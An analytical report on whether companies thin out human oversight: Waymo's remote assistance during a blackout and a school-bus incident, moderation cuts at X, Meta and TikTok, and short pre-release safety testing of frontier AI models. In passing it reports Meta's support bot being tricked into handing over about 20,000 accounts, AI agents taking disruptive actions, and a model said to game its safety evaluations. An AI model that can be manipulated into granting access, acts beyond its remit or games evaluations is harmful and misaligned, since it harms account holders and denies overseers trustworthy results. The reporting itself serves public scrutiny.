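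SFCTA reports that after the blackout, Waymo introduced a system for sorting requests by priority and gave its hotline staff more training. Sorting can help even without more staff. If six of the 60 waiting cases involve blocked emergency vehicles, ten reviewers can take all six as soon as they finish their current cases. In an unsorted queue, one of those six could be last and wait about 36 minutes. But with sorting, the other 54 cases wait longer.

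Waymo's software update for power cuts should also reduce the number of requests. Waymo declined to tell the city when it would increase its operational capacity, so outsiders can't tell whether it also hired people. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative had refused at a public meeting in January to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets.

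Waymo's account of the blackout suggested dilution, which remains the most plausible description, but proving it would require staffing and request figures from before December 2025. The case for calling it a cut is weak because there is no sign that Waymo had dismissed agents. The role of cost pressure is also an inference. Keeping few spare agents would have saved Waymo money, but the company may not have foreseen that so many cars would request help at once.

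### California's new response times

Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the problems during the blackout showed a need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey's report found no federal standards for this work.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, driverless-car companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and police can cite a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can order cars out of an area. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and violations can lead to restrictions or a permit suspension, according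 to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The rules also set licensing and training requirements for remote staff.

The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The 30-second rule sets the result and lets each company work out how many people it needs. In the earlier example, nine reviewers would miss a 30-second limit in 60 percent of cases, and twelve would miss it in 10 percent. A company that staffs its hotline for an average day is therefore likely to break the rule during a blackout, when emergency services need the hotline most.

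But the rule covers telephone calls from emergency services, not requests for advice sent by the cars. A company could answer every call within 30 seconds while hundreds of its cars waited for advice. The power to clear an area helps if the cars can move without an agent.

### The school bus in Austin

Agents can also respond promptly but give the wrong answer. After the 2025–26 school year began, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that several Waymo cars had illegally passed buses while children were getting on or off. On December 10, 2025, Waymo notified federal regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

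On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped before any other vehicle did and sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Another Waymo car was involved in an incident with a school bus two days later.

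The agent's location matters because critics had focused on Waymo's overseas staff. In his report, Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. The NTSB has not yet established why the agent answered wrongly. The agent was working in Michigan, so distance to the Philippines cannot explain the error, but a poor image, a hurried decision or a lapse of attention of the kind vigilance research describes still could.

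The case also tests the companies' assurance that a car will reject unsafe advice. Waymo's cars can reject a suggested path if, for example, their sensors show that a cyclist is about to enter it. The car in Austin needed the agent to identify something that its own software could not identify with confidence, so it had less information for recognizing a wrong answer.

Human review can therefore make a cautious system less safe. Suppose cars stop correctly for 1,000 school buses and send an agent questions about 100 of them. If agents wrongly answer "No" 2 percent of the time, two cars will drive past boarding children. If the cars stayed stopped in all uncertain cases, neither would pass illegally, but cars would sometimes wait behind parked buses unnecessarily. Waymo has to balance these errors. More agents would help only if extra time or a second opinion made their answers more accurate.

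In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving safety, criticizes Waymo for repeated fixes that didn't work. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. But human drivers did no better in the January incident, when five other vehicles also passed the bus.

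This case isn't clearly a cut, dilution or substitution. The NTSB's account gives no sign that the agent was overworked, that Waymo had reduced its staff, or that there was cost pressure. A commercial motive for refusing to suspend the service is plausible, because refusing kept rides and revenue, but this is an inference. The episode does show that the recall, a one-time measure, didn't remove the need for accurate human answers.

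### Can better software justify fewer staff per car?

Waymo argues that the number of cars per agent is a poor guide to safety. In its reply to Markey, the company wrote that software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that staffing will "change accordingly" as the decline continues. If a fleet drives 50 percent more miles but sends a third fewer requests per mile, the total number of requests stays the same, and the same agents could handle them without giving each one less attention.

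Waymo's fleet has grown since the company published its staffing figures, reaching about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October 2026, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. Keeping the February ratio of 43 vehicles per agent would take 93 to 105 agents on duty. If Waymo still had 70 on duty, each would support 57 to 64 vehicles. There appears to be no newer public figure for the number of agents, so either is possible.

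Rides have also increased, from 400,000 a week in February to more than half a million in November. These figures may understate the growth in work for agents, because empty cars can also get stuck at junctions. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but that nearly half the miles it now drives are without a passenger.

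A larger team can also work more efficiently. Suppose the earlier example doubles to 160 cases an hour and 20 reviewers. The average wait falls from 1.2 minutes to about 23 seconds, because all the reviewers are less likely to be busy at once. The company could remove one reviewer and still have an average wait of 45 seconds.

That efficiency doesn't help when an event affects the whole fleet. If arrivals double for an hour, 20 reviewers clear the backlog in three hours, just as ten did with half the workload. With 19 reviewers, it takes more than four hours. A growing company can therefore have fewer staff per car and shorter ordinary waits, yet recover more slowly from a blackout.

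Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. According to company figures in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. In February, the company had reported 90 percent fewer of these more serious crashes over its first 127 million miles. The record therefore gives no sign that collisions became more common as the fleet grew.

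Those figures make it unlikely that thin remote staffing is causing many serious crashes. They are weaker evidence about the harm that agents are there to prevent, such as a car blocking an ambulance or passing a school bus without hitting anyone. A few hours of blackout also barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles, even if the delays could have led to deaths.

Waymo also paid for an outside audit of its remote assistance in 2025. The certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at a Waymo centre, reviewed training and daily operations, and confirmed that the work followed an industry standard. But an auditor can confirm that every agent is well prepared without establishing how many agents it would take to help hundreds of cars at once.

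Waymo could settle the question by publishing the number of requests per mile, the share that agents answer within a set time, and the longest waits during a surge. A falling number of requests per mile and short waits would support its claim that better software has made up for fewer staff per car. If requests per mile fell but waits during surges grew longer, the software would be improving while the human backup weakened.

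### Removing the person from the car

The largest saving comes from removing the employee who sits in the car. A fleet of 3,000 cars with one person on duty in each would need 3,000 people, compared with Waymo's 70 remote agents. Every driverless-taxi company has a financial reason to remove that employee, because paying someone to sit in each car would eliminate much of the advantage over an ordinary taxi. That motive alone doesn't show that a particular company did so too early.

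Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees in the cars as safety monitors. By August 2026 its fleet there appeared to be running without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Software and remote staff replaced people who could see the road and intervene immediately.

Tesla's remote operators have more control than Waymo's agents. Tesla said in its reply to Markey that, as a last resort, its operators can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour to move it out of a difficult position. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

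Remote driving brings its own risks. Federal filings describe five Tesla crashes that happened while remote operators were in control (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*). Every remote takeover in the filings ended in a collision, but the filings are crash reports, so they leave out any takeover that went well. Five crashes would be far more alarming in 50 takeovers than in 50,000. Tesla refused to tell Markey how often its staff intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

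Tesla was under public pressure to expand. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said it would have at least 500 robotaxis in the Austin area by the end of 2025. Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) reports that it had 59 in three Texas cities in June 2026. The missed target makes it plausible that Tesla was in a hurry to remove its monitors. But it kept them for about a year and expanded far more slowly than promised, which would also fit waiting for its software to improve.

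In 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. The car had moved before anyone could usefully advise it, so the crash doesn't show that Cruise had too few remote staff. But the risk of losing a permit gives its rivals a reason to keep paying for backup that rarely seems necessary.

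Companies can also put people back in the car. After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the company paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It kept testing on freeways, with specialists behind the wheel.

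## What happened when social media platforms cut their moderators?

Social media platforms, like driverless-taxi companies, use people to settle cases that software can't. A platform's classifiers scan what users post and automatically remove the clearest violations. Reviewers judge many of the posts that users report or that the classifiers flag as uncertain. Users can appeal decisions, and quality checkers recheck a sample of past decisions to estimate how often the software and the reviewers are wrong.

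Every month, the platform pays for computing, reviewers, engineers who maintain the software, and people who hear appeals and check quality. Users may notice when a report gets no answer, but they can't see when the platform has stopped checking its own decisions.

### Why software still needs reviewers

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 posts made on Twitter (now X) on September 21, 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful. None of the classifiers they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. The false alarms included crude insults that didn't target a protected group and posts that quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

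The best classifiers were much more useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent by score. In 100,000 typical tweets, that group would contain 3,200, of which about 145 would be hateful. If software removed the whole group, about 95 percent of the removals would be mistakes. A reviewer who reads 100 tweets an hour could sort the group in 32 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the full set.

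The researchers then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and three people review each of the top-ranked ones. With the staffing X reported in 2023, reviewers would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80 percent of that engagement would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue ($66 million a year) for English alone, and 7.9 percent (about $400 million) for all eight languages.

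Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. They note that hiring reviewers for English would cost far less than the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, which is 10 percent of global turnover. But a company that sees only a one-in-ten chance of paying that fine has an expected penalty of 1 percent of turnover, so it would still save money by not hiring the reviewers. The simulation also assumes that three reviewers together reach the right answer, although the native speakers who labelled the tweets agreed only moderately.

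### What Twitter cut

Twitter was removing little hate speech even before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Five months after collecting a set of tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that 80 percent of the hateful ones were still online. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. Scams and adult content disappeared far more often, so Twitter was able to enforce some of its rules. The five months include Musk's first months as owner, but the researchers attribute the result mainly to the earlier moderation team, which was in place for roughly the first month.

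Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to make X disclose its staffing before and after the takeover. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives these worldwide figures:

| Staff | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
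| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

X listed 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region but more than 2,000 moderators there, so it evidently counted the two groups differently. Even so, it kept most of its moderators and lost most of its safety engineers. If those engineers maintained the software that detects and sorts harmful posts, X made its deepest cut to maintenance work that users never see.

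The remaining moderators probably had more work. X received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in Australia between January 24, 2022 and the takeover, and about 830,000 in the shorter period from then until the end of May 2023. Daily reports rose 23 percent, from roughly 3,100 to 3,800, while the total number of moderators fell by 13 percent. If reports rose at the same rate elsewhere, each moderator had about 42 percent more reports to judge.

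X also became slower to respond to reports of hateful conduct. The median response time rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay matters more for direct messages because X had no software to detect hateful ones and relied entirely on users' reports. It identified only 18 hateful direct messages in the 16 months that eSafety asked about.

According to Social Media Today, X later listed 1,849 moderators. That is about a fifth fewer than in May 2023, if X counted them the same way, and amounts to one moderator for every 297,000 users. This ratio doesn't show how many cases each moderator handles.

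### Did the cuts increase hate speech?

Researchers agree that hate speech on X rose around the time of the takeover. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) examined users who posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022 and found that the average share of their tweets that were hateful quadrupled immediately after the takeover. A one-month increase could have been a brief reaction to the news, so a later study followed the platform for longer.

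Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, collected English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They searched for a list of hateful terms, then used software to discard posts that were probably not hostile. They read 100 of the remaining posts and found 91 clearly harmful. Scaling up from short samples, they estimated that weekly hate posts rose from 2,179 before Musk's purchase of the platform to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50 percent. Ordinary posts rose by 8 percent, so greater activity on X explains only a small part of the increase.

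Posts with a transphobic slur rose the most, from 115 a week to 418. One week in April 2023 stood out because of a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Without the worst week, hate posts rose 44 percent overall.

Likes on hate posts rose by 70 percent, though the study's abstract describes this as a doubling. The paper gives the rise in likes on ordinary posts as 4 percent in one place and 24 percent in another, while its weekly averages imply 32 percent. If the averages are right, likes on hate posts rose by about 29 percent relative to likes on ordinary posts.

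Hickey and colleagues measured a narrow kind of hate speech, the open use of a few slurs. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in eight languages, or nearly 1.6 million a week. Even if only a tenth of those were in English, Hickey and colleagues' method would have caught less than 2 percent of the English ones. The use of those slurs may have changed by more or by less than other hate speech did.

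The increase is also hard to attribute to staffing, because it began just before Musk completed the purchase, when the old moderation team was still at work. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have anticipated looser rules, but they make no causal claim.

If 80 of every 100 hateful tweets stayed online under the old team, as Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest, ending removals altogether would have raised the number online by 25 percent, from 80 to 100. Hickey and colleagues found an increase twice as large. Weaker removal therefore can't explain the whole rise unless it also encouraged people to post more hate or kept repeat offenders on the platform. This calculation is rough because Twitter may have removed open slurs more often than other hate speech.

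Two policy changes at X may have had such effects. X adopted a policy called "Freedom of Speech not Reach", under which it labels some hateful posts and shows them to fewer people instead of removing them. It also let banned users return. Media reports put the number of reinstated accounts at 62,000. X told eSafety it had reinstated 6,103, apparently in Australia, of which 194 had been suspended for hateful conduct. X did not watch those accounts more closely after their return.

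Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, blamed the rise in hate speech on the combination of reinstated accounts and fewer safety staff, calling it "a bit of a perfect storm" in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. That is plausible, but the rise doesn't show how much each contributed. The slower response times are better evidence of the effect of the staff cuts, because deciding to tolerate more content doesn't by itself slow down responses to reports. They show a moderate loss of service, especially for direct messages.

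### Meta gives reviewers' work to AI

Meta is cutting human reviewers and replacing them with large language models. By June 2026 these models had taken over about half of human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the same report, says Meta had reached that share in 2025.

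*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) has a misleading title, because Meta's goal is for AI to do 90 percent of the review work for some types of content, not to replace 90 percent of its reviewers. The change would still be large for reviewers. For example, if AI's share of 1,000 daily requests rose from 50 to 90 percent, reviewers would judge 100 a day instead of 500.

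Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says AI does the work better. Cost pressure is plausible even at such a profitable company. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and analysts expect this to use up its operating cash for the year.

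Politis was summarising an August 2026 Reuters investigation into a wider restructuring called Project OT. Meta had considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60 percent and giving much of their work to AI. It cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, on May 20, but cancelled a second round planned for November. Meta confirmed the project existed and said it had left out several major units, but would not name the teams it had considered.

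The investigation provides only indirect evidence about moderation. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40 percent in a year, according to internal data, and that an internal post blamed unchecked AI agents for some disruptive actions. Those agents were changing software, not moderating posts. But APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* says the May lay-offs included employees from integrity teams, which work against hate speech, harassment and disinformation.

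Accounts differ on how much Meta's moderation teams have shrunk. Harrison Dupré, summarising what employees told the Guardian in November 2026, describes some teams as having half or two-thirds of their former staff. According to the Guardian passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, which would leave as little as a third. Neither account gives the number of teams affected. One employee also said they had tried to contact teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them.

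### What did Meta's test measure?

Meta's figures of 13 percent fewer mistakes and 10 percent more violations found compare the AI with human reviewers. If reviewers made 100 mistakes and found 1,000 violations in a set of posts, the AI would have made 87 mistakes and found 1,100 violations. Meta's statement doesn't include the actual error rates, the number of posts, the languages, or how the company decided which answers were correct.

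It does say that the results are averages. In this invented example, the AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall even though its error rate in smaller languages is more than twice that of the reviewers:

| Posts | Share of the test | Reviewers' error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 95% | 10% | 8% |
| Smaller languages | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| All posts | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

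Results probably vary by type of content. Meta wrote in March that, in early tests, its AI had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The later average gains are far smaller. If that early result held up, the AI must have gained much less on other kinds of content, and it may have done worse than people on some.

The test may also be out of date. Meta gave the same two figures in June and again in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests". By June it had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. If the figures came from a system built on Gemini, they don't show how accurate Muse Spark is.

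Comparing AI with people also leaves out the option of using both. Tonneau and colleagues argue that software should choose which posts people review, because software alone would leave more hate online and remove more legitimate speech. Their results may understate how well Meta's models perform, because Meta has trained its models on a platform's past decisions and the researchers didn't do this with GPT-5.1. To justify removing the reviewers, Meta would need to show that AI alone does at least as well as AI with reviewers.

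Figures for how much content Meta removes also wouldn't show whether the quality of its review declined. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* notes that Meta relaxed its rules in early 2025 to allow more derogatory language, and separately reversed what it considered excessive enforcement. Either change could have reduced removals without making review worse.

### TikTok's accuracy figure

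TikTok also cut hundreds of jobs in a shift towards AI moderation, according to an October 2024 Reuters report cited by Tonneau and colleagues. In 2025 it moved to cut more trust and safety jobs, including in Berlin and London, and trade unions objected that AI was not ready to do the work. Because the unions want to protect jobs and TikTok wants to save on wages, independent evidence is needed to judge whether AI is ready.

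The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation data. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of those decisions later proved accurate.

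Applied to 112 million removals, these percentages imply about 2.5 million mistaken ones in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day. That may still be a good record, since human reviewers would also make mistakes at such a scale. The percentages are strong evidence if TikTok re-examined a random sample of removals, but weak evidence if it counted every removal that nobody appealed as correct.

The accuracy figure also covers only the posts the software acted on. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, of which 976 break the rules, and misses another 976 rule-breaking posts. Its removals would be 97.6 percent accurate, but it would have caught only half of the violations. Unions and TikTok could therefore both be right if the software wrongly removes few posts but misses harmful ones that people would have recognised.

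### Moderators for each language

A platform can have many moderators but none who understand a particular language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used the EU reports to compare the number of moderators with the volume of posts in each language. YouTube and Meta had moderators in many languages, but millions of EU users on smaller platforms, including X, were posting in languages with no human moderator. They included 8 million LinkedIn users, or 16 percent of its EU users, and 7 million Snapchat users, according to The Media Leader.

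Even widely spoken languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic consistently had fewer moderators than English relative to the volume of posts. In Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, X's reported staffing meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, but hardly at all in the other three languages. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because it had more posts and partly because its classifiers were less accurate. Cutting every language team by the same percentage would therefore reduce protection unequally.

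The EU reports published before 2026 are a poor basis for measuring such cuts over time, because their formats and reporting periods varied until the European Commission standardised them. Platforms published the first reports in the common format in February 2026. Google warned against adding up its moderators by language, because the total might not match the number of individual people, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). For example, a company might count a person who reviews both Czech and Slovak once under each language. If it then starts listing people only under their main language, it will appear to have lost a moderator when nobody has left.

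The reports also include some moderators who work mainly on content from outside the EU. TikTok and Facebook both said some of their EU staff focus on languages of other countries, and TikTok gave Turkish and Arabic as examples. X said its 1,849 moderators did not work only on EU matters. The earlier reports are still useful for finding languages with no moderators. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which compared reports from late 2024 and early 2025, found very limited moderation capacity in smaller languages on Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube.

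### Is AI review an improvement?

AI has a clear advantage where no human reviewer is available. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. A mediocre AI reviewer may protect a small language community better than no reviewer, even if it is worse than a fluent person. Meta also says it can expand capacity in any language when needed, which would take much longer by hiring and training people.

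AI can also notice patterns that a person looking at one item would miss. In Meta's early tests, it prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless alone. It also found about 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta chose these examples itself, but scams leave technical traces, and people disagree less about what counts as a scam than about what counts as satire or an insult.

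Moderation can also harm the people who do it. Heer quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who points out that critics object both to people having to watch traumatic material and to those people losing their jobs to AI. Meta says it wants to give AI tasks such as the repeated review of graphic content. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta has outsourced such work to Kenya, where its contractor faced accusations of mistreating poorly paid staff. Keeping every human review job would not clearly be better for these workers.

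A company could spare people from most graphic material and still employ them as moderators. AI could judge most videos of extreme violence while people decide whether a sentence is hateful, satirical or a quotation. This would reduce the harm to moderators without ending it, because repeated exposure to hateful text can also make people suffer. Meta's March plan describes a similar division, with people making the most complex decisions, but the employees complain that Meta has removed too many of the people who could make them.

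The available evidence favours AI for moderating scams and some graphic content, though most of it comes from Meta. For hate speech that depends on context, independent evidence from Tonneau and colleagues favours keeping human moderators, and Meta employees say the company's systems have particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. The changes at X are easier to judge because X told eSafety that it had lost many safety staff and was responding more slowly, and it did not claim that better software had made up for this.

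### The upkeep that remains

Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so automation leaves it with fewer new training examples. If people handle 10 percent of requests instead of 50, they will produce a fifth as many new decisions. Most of these will probably concern difficult cases, so Meta could miss new mistakes in cases its AI classifies as easy.

Meta has moved thousands of employees into AI roles, and Politis reports that producing training data was one of the priorities. But much of that data apparently had nothing to do with moderation. The Next Web describes engineers writing software puzzles for Meta's models, work that won't help the models detect new insults in languages such as Bengali. No public figure shows how many people still label posts for Meta's moderation systems.

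Appeals are another continuing expense, because users need a way to get wrongful removals corrected. Meta says people will keep playing a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. Its employees say users now have more trouble getting mistakes fixed, and even someone who knows a Meta employee may struggle to reach a person who can help. These accounts could both be true if Meta still has people reviewing appeals but too few to do it promptly.

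Outside appeals suggest that many disputed decisions deserve review. Independent dispute bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. That rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to pursue a case they expect to win, and 1,800 cases are very few compared with TikTok's 112 million removals.

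Meta has also introduced an AI assistant that helps users report content, follow appeals and recover accounts. In June 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, as Hutchinson reports. Human support staff also fall for such tricks, but an attacker can repeat a trick that works on a bot thousands of times. Meta therefore has to keep testing the assistant against new attacks, and this recurring cost partly offsets the savings on staff.

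Someone also has to check the AI's decisions independently. The employees in the Financial Times report said Meta lacked adequate performance measures and enough oversight for such a fast change. Meta rejects this. Teams of human reviewers used to assess whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread toxic content, but WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported that Meta planned to give this work to AI as well. If similar models both moderate posts and assess the risks of new features, they may miss the same problems.

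The new EU reports should let outsiders make some of these checks. According to Maynard, they give the number of moderators by language and the accuracy of automated moderation, including *precision* (the share of flagged items that break the rules) and *recall* (the share of violations that the system finds). If Meta's reviewers for a language decreased while precision and recall held steady, its claim to have found a better replacement would be much stronger. The employees would probably be right if recall fell in the languages that lost the most reviewers. Either result would depend on platforms continuing to pay people fluent in each language to judge random samples.

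## Does safety testing of AI models shrink under competition?

An AI company replaces its main product several times a year, whereas a social media platform's moderation software changes gradually. Much of the evidence that the old model was safe doesn't carry over to the new one, so the developer has to test each major model for dangerous abilities, have staff and contractors red-team it, give outside evaluators access, and write a report called a *system card*.

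The tests are fairly cheap. In November 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set 170 tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and allowed up to 32 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. One attempt at every task would use at most 5.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $27,000 at an invented price of $5 per million. Red-teaming costs are similar. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). At an invented rate of $200 an hour, that would cost about $15,000.

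Philanthropy covers part of the cost of outside safety checks on some of the world's most valuable companies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their findings, but some decline, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR accepts access and tokens from companies but no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It relies on donors and was seeking more funding as of its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

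The developer's employees also have to set up secure access and oversee the evaluators, and long evaluations can interfere with release dates (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Delay is probably the largest cost. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day (another invented figure), waiting two weeks would postpone $140 million of revenue.

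### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, citing eight people familiar with the testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had gone through six months of tests. The sources said that testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

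The sources also complained that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning models on specialised data, for example to see how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but had done so only with older, less capable models. They also objected that OpenAI ran some tests on *checkpoints*, versions saved before training had finished, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

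OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that automation had made testing faster, and that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR's account of testing o3, one of the models in question, supports part of the complaint. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, the evaluation was "conducted in a relatively short time" and used only simple *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results may have understated what o3 could do.

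However, six months is a doubtful baseline. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* points out that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch but did not say how long they had access. GPT-4 was also the first model for which OpenAI supported independent evaluations before release, so some of the time was probably spent working out how to do them.

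### Testing windows since 2024

Miclchen used an AI model to collect published testing times and spot-checked the results. The table shows a selection of these, plus the figure for Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic's system card. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
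| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
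| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had more time with o3, the model at the centre of the Financial Times report, than with o1-preview seven months earlier. The fall from months to days or weeks had happened by September 2024. The list is also incomplete, because companies often don't disclose how long testers had.

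Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks, and nearly all these testing windows were shorter. Only GPT-5's came close, since METR received access four weeks before release and worked on the model for three.

The number of models has grown too. Between February 5 and September 1, 2026, Anthropic released at least seven models with system cards: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. (Fable and Mythos models with the same number share one underlying model.) An outside team that spent 20 business days on each would need 140 days, nearly every working day in that period, leaving little time to test models from OpenAI or Google. Frequent releases can therefore reduce the outside testing each model gets, even if no company shortens its testing windows.

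### Who tested the models of 2026?

OpenAI's practice varied from model to model. METR, UK AISI and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested GPT-5.6. The US government cleared the model on June 26 under a voluntary scheme, and OpenAI released it publicly on July 9, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. UK AISI and Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

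But in March OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro, probably the world's best model at the time for many risky tasks, without a system card of its own. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports no sign of any safety tests on it, and traces the same gap in OpenAI's Pro models back to at least o3-pro. If a Pro model is the ordinary model with more computing for each answer, some of the ordinary model's test results still apply, but they can't show the added capabilities that customers pay for.

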